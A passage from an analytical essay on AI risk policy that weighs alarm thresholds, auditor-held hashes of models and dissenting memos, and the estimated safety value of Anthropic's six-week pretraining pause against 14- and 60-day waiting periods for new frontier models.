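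The acceptable rate of false alarms follows from the threshold for acting. If a government acts whenever the chance of disaster reaches 5 percent, up to 19 of every 20 alarms will be false. If each alarm has a 5 percent chance of being right, there is about a 60 percent chance that the first ten will all be false. Officials who have not explained this in advance will probably lose public support long before the tenth. But stating a rate can also give careless forecasters an excuse for their errors. The only protection is to score their forecasts over many cases. Disasters are too rare for that, so the scoring has to use smaller events such as security breaches and failed tests.

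Research is usually worth funding if the answer could change the decision and will arrive before the deadline. But *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that gathering direct evidence of AI risk, and even much indirect evidence, typically requires building powerful AI, which would increase the risk if the risk is real. The paper therefore recommends looking for theoretical evidence as well. Theory cannot settle everything, since its conclusions depend on assumptions about systems that nobody has built. Funding research can also become a way to avoid decisions, because there is always another experiment to run, so a fair judge should ask what result would have changed the funder's mind.

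Dissent is the easiest of these things to preserve, but also the easiest to falsify. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash of each version of a model, then wait a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything except safety tests. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. An employee could likewise send an auditor the hash of a dissenting memo, keep the memo private, and prove years later that nobody had rewritten it.

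A hash alone would not stop someone from filing ten contradictory memos and revealing only the one that turned out to be right, so the auditor should keep complete copies and publish how many memos each person has filed. The archive should include arguments that the danger was exaggerated and a random sample of ordinary memos, because an archive of only warnings would make the danger look obvious. Even a complete archive can't prove that anyone in charge read the memos, and people who expect a future inquiry may write to protect themselves instead of saying what they think.

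### Working through a six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

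In the AI Futures Project's model, six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during those weeks, so by January it may have better methods for training its AI model.

To see what this implies for *e*, suppose that one extra year for safety research would avert a fifth of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and that shorter delays help in proportion. This figure is invented, but some such figure is necessary to turn time into safety. A delay of 2.5 days then gives

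*e* = 0.2 × 2.5 ÷ 365,

or about 0.14 percent. If the whole six weeks had counted, *e* would have been about 2.3 percent. Using the length of the pause instead of the modelled delay therefore makes the response look about 17 times as effective as it is, and its alarm threshold 17 times too low. If the response costs a ten-thousandth of the possible loss, the threshold is about 7 percent with the modelled delay, but only 0.4 percent with the full six weeks.

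Waiting periods do better in the model. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. The table applies the invented assumption about safety research to all three responses. The last column shows the most that would be worth giving up for each response if a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100,000 units.

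| Response | Modelled delay | *e* | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 0.14% | 14 units |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | 37 days | 2.0% | 203 units |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days | 6.9% | 690 units |

The comparison is rough because the first row concerns dangerous capabilities and the others concern superintelligence. The waits also apply to every new model, while Anthropic has announced only one pretraining delay. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest a less dramatic rule, applied repeatedly, can gain more time than a single pause. Gould and Bostock point out that even the 60-day wait falls well short of the extra "year or two" Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind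 the new one.

The low *e* for the six-week delay includes only the benefit of time, but Amodei gave security and alignment as the delay's main purposes. Suppose six weeks of security work would avert one catastrophe in a hundred by preventing theft of the model. The total *e* would then rise from 0.14 to 1.14 percent, and the highest worthwhile cost from 14 to 114 units. Nobody has published an estimate of this benefit, which could easily matter more than the two or three days.

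The calculation also leaves out what other companies do. Anthropic's delay may postpone nothing if a rival reaches the same capability first, but its effect could be several times larger if rivals follow its example. Amodei relies on the second possibility when he describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Lotz reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own in November, on the day Amodei announced the delay. But OpenAI had already delayed its own training in September, so these proposals are weak evidence that Anthropic's example changed its plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead by example, and that this encourages others to race. He adds that a company can also set an example from second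 place, as Amodei admits.

A visible sacrifice may also make later agreements easier. Westover argues that slowing down now shows that a company is serious, whereas a promise to stop when things become dangerous is hard to believe. This only works if outsiders can tell that the company gave something up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. If so, the delay set the company back very little, which makes it easier to justify but a much weaker signal. An auditor with the company's training schedule from October could settle the question.
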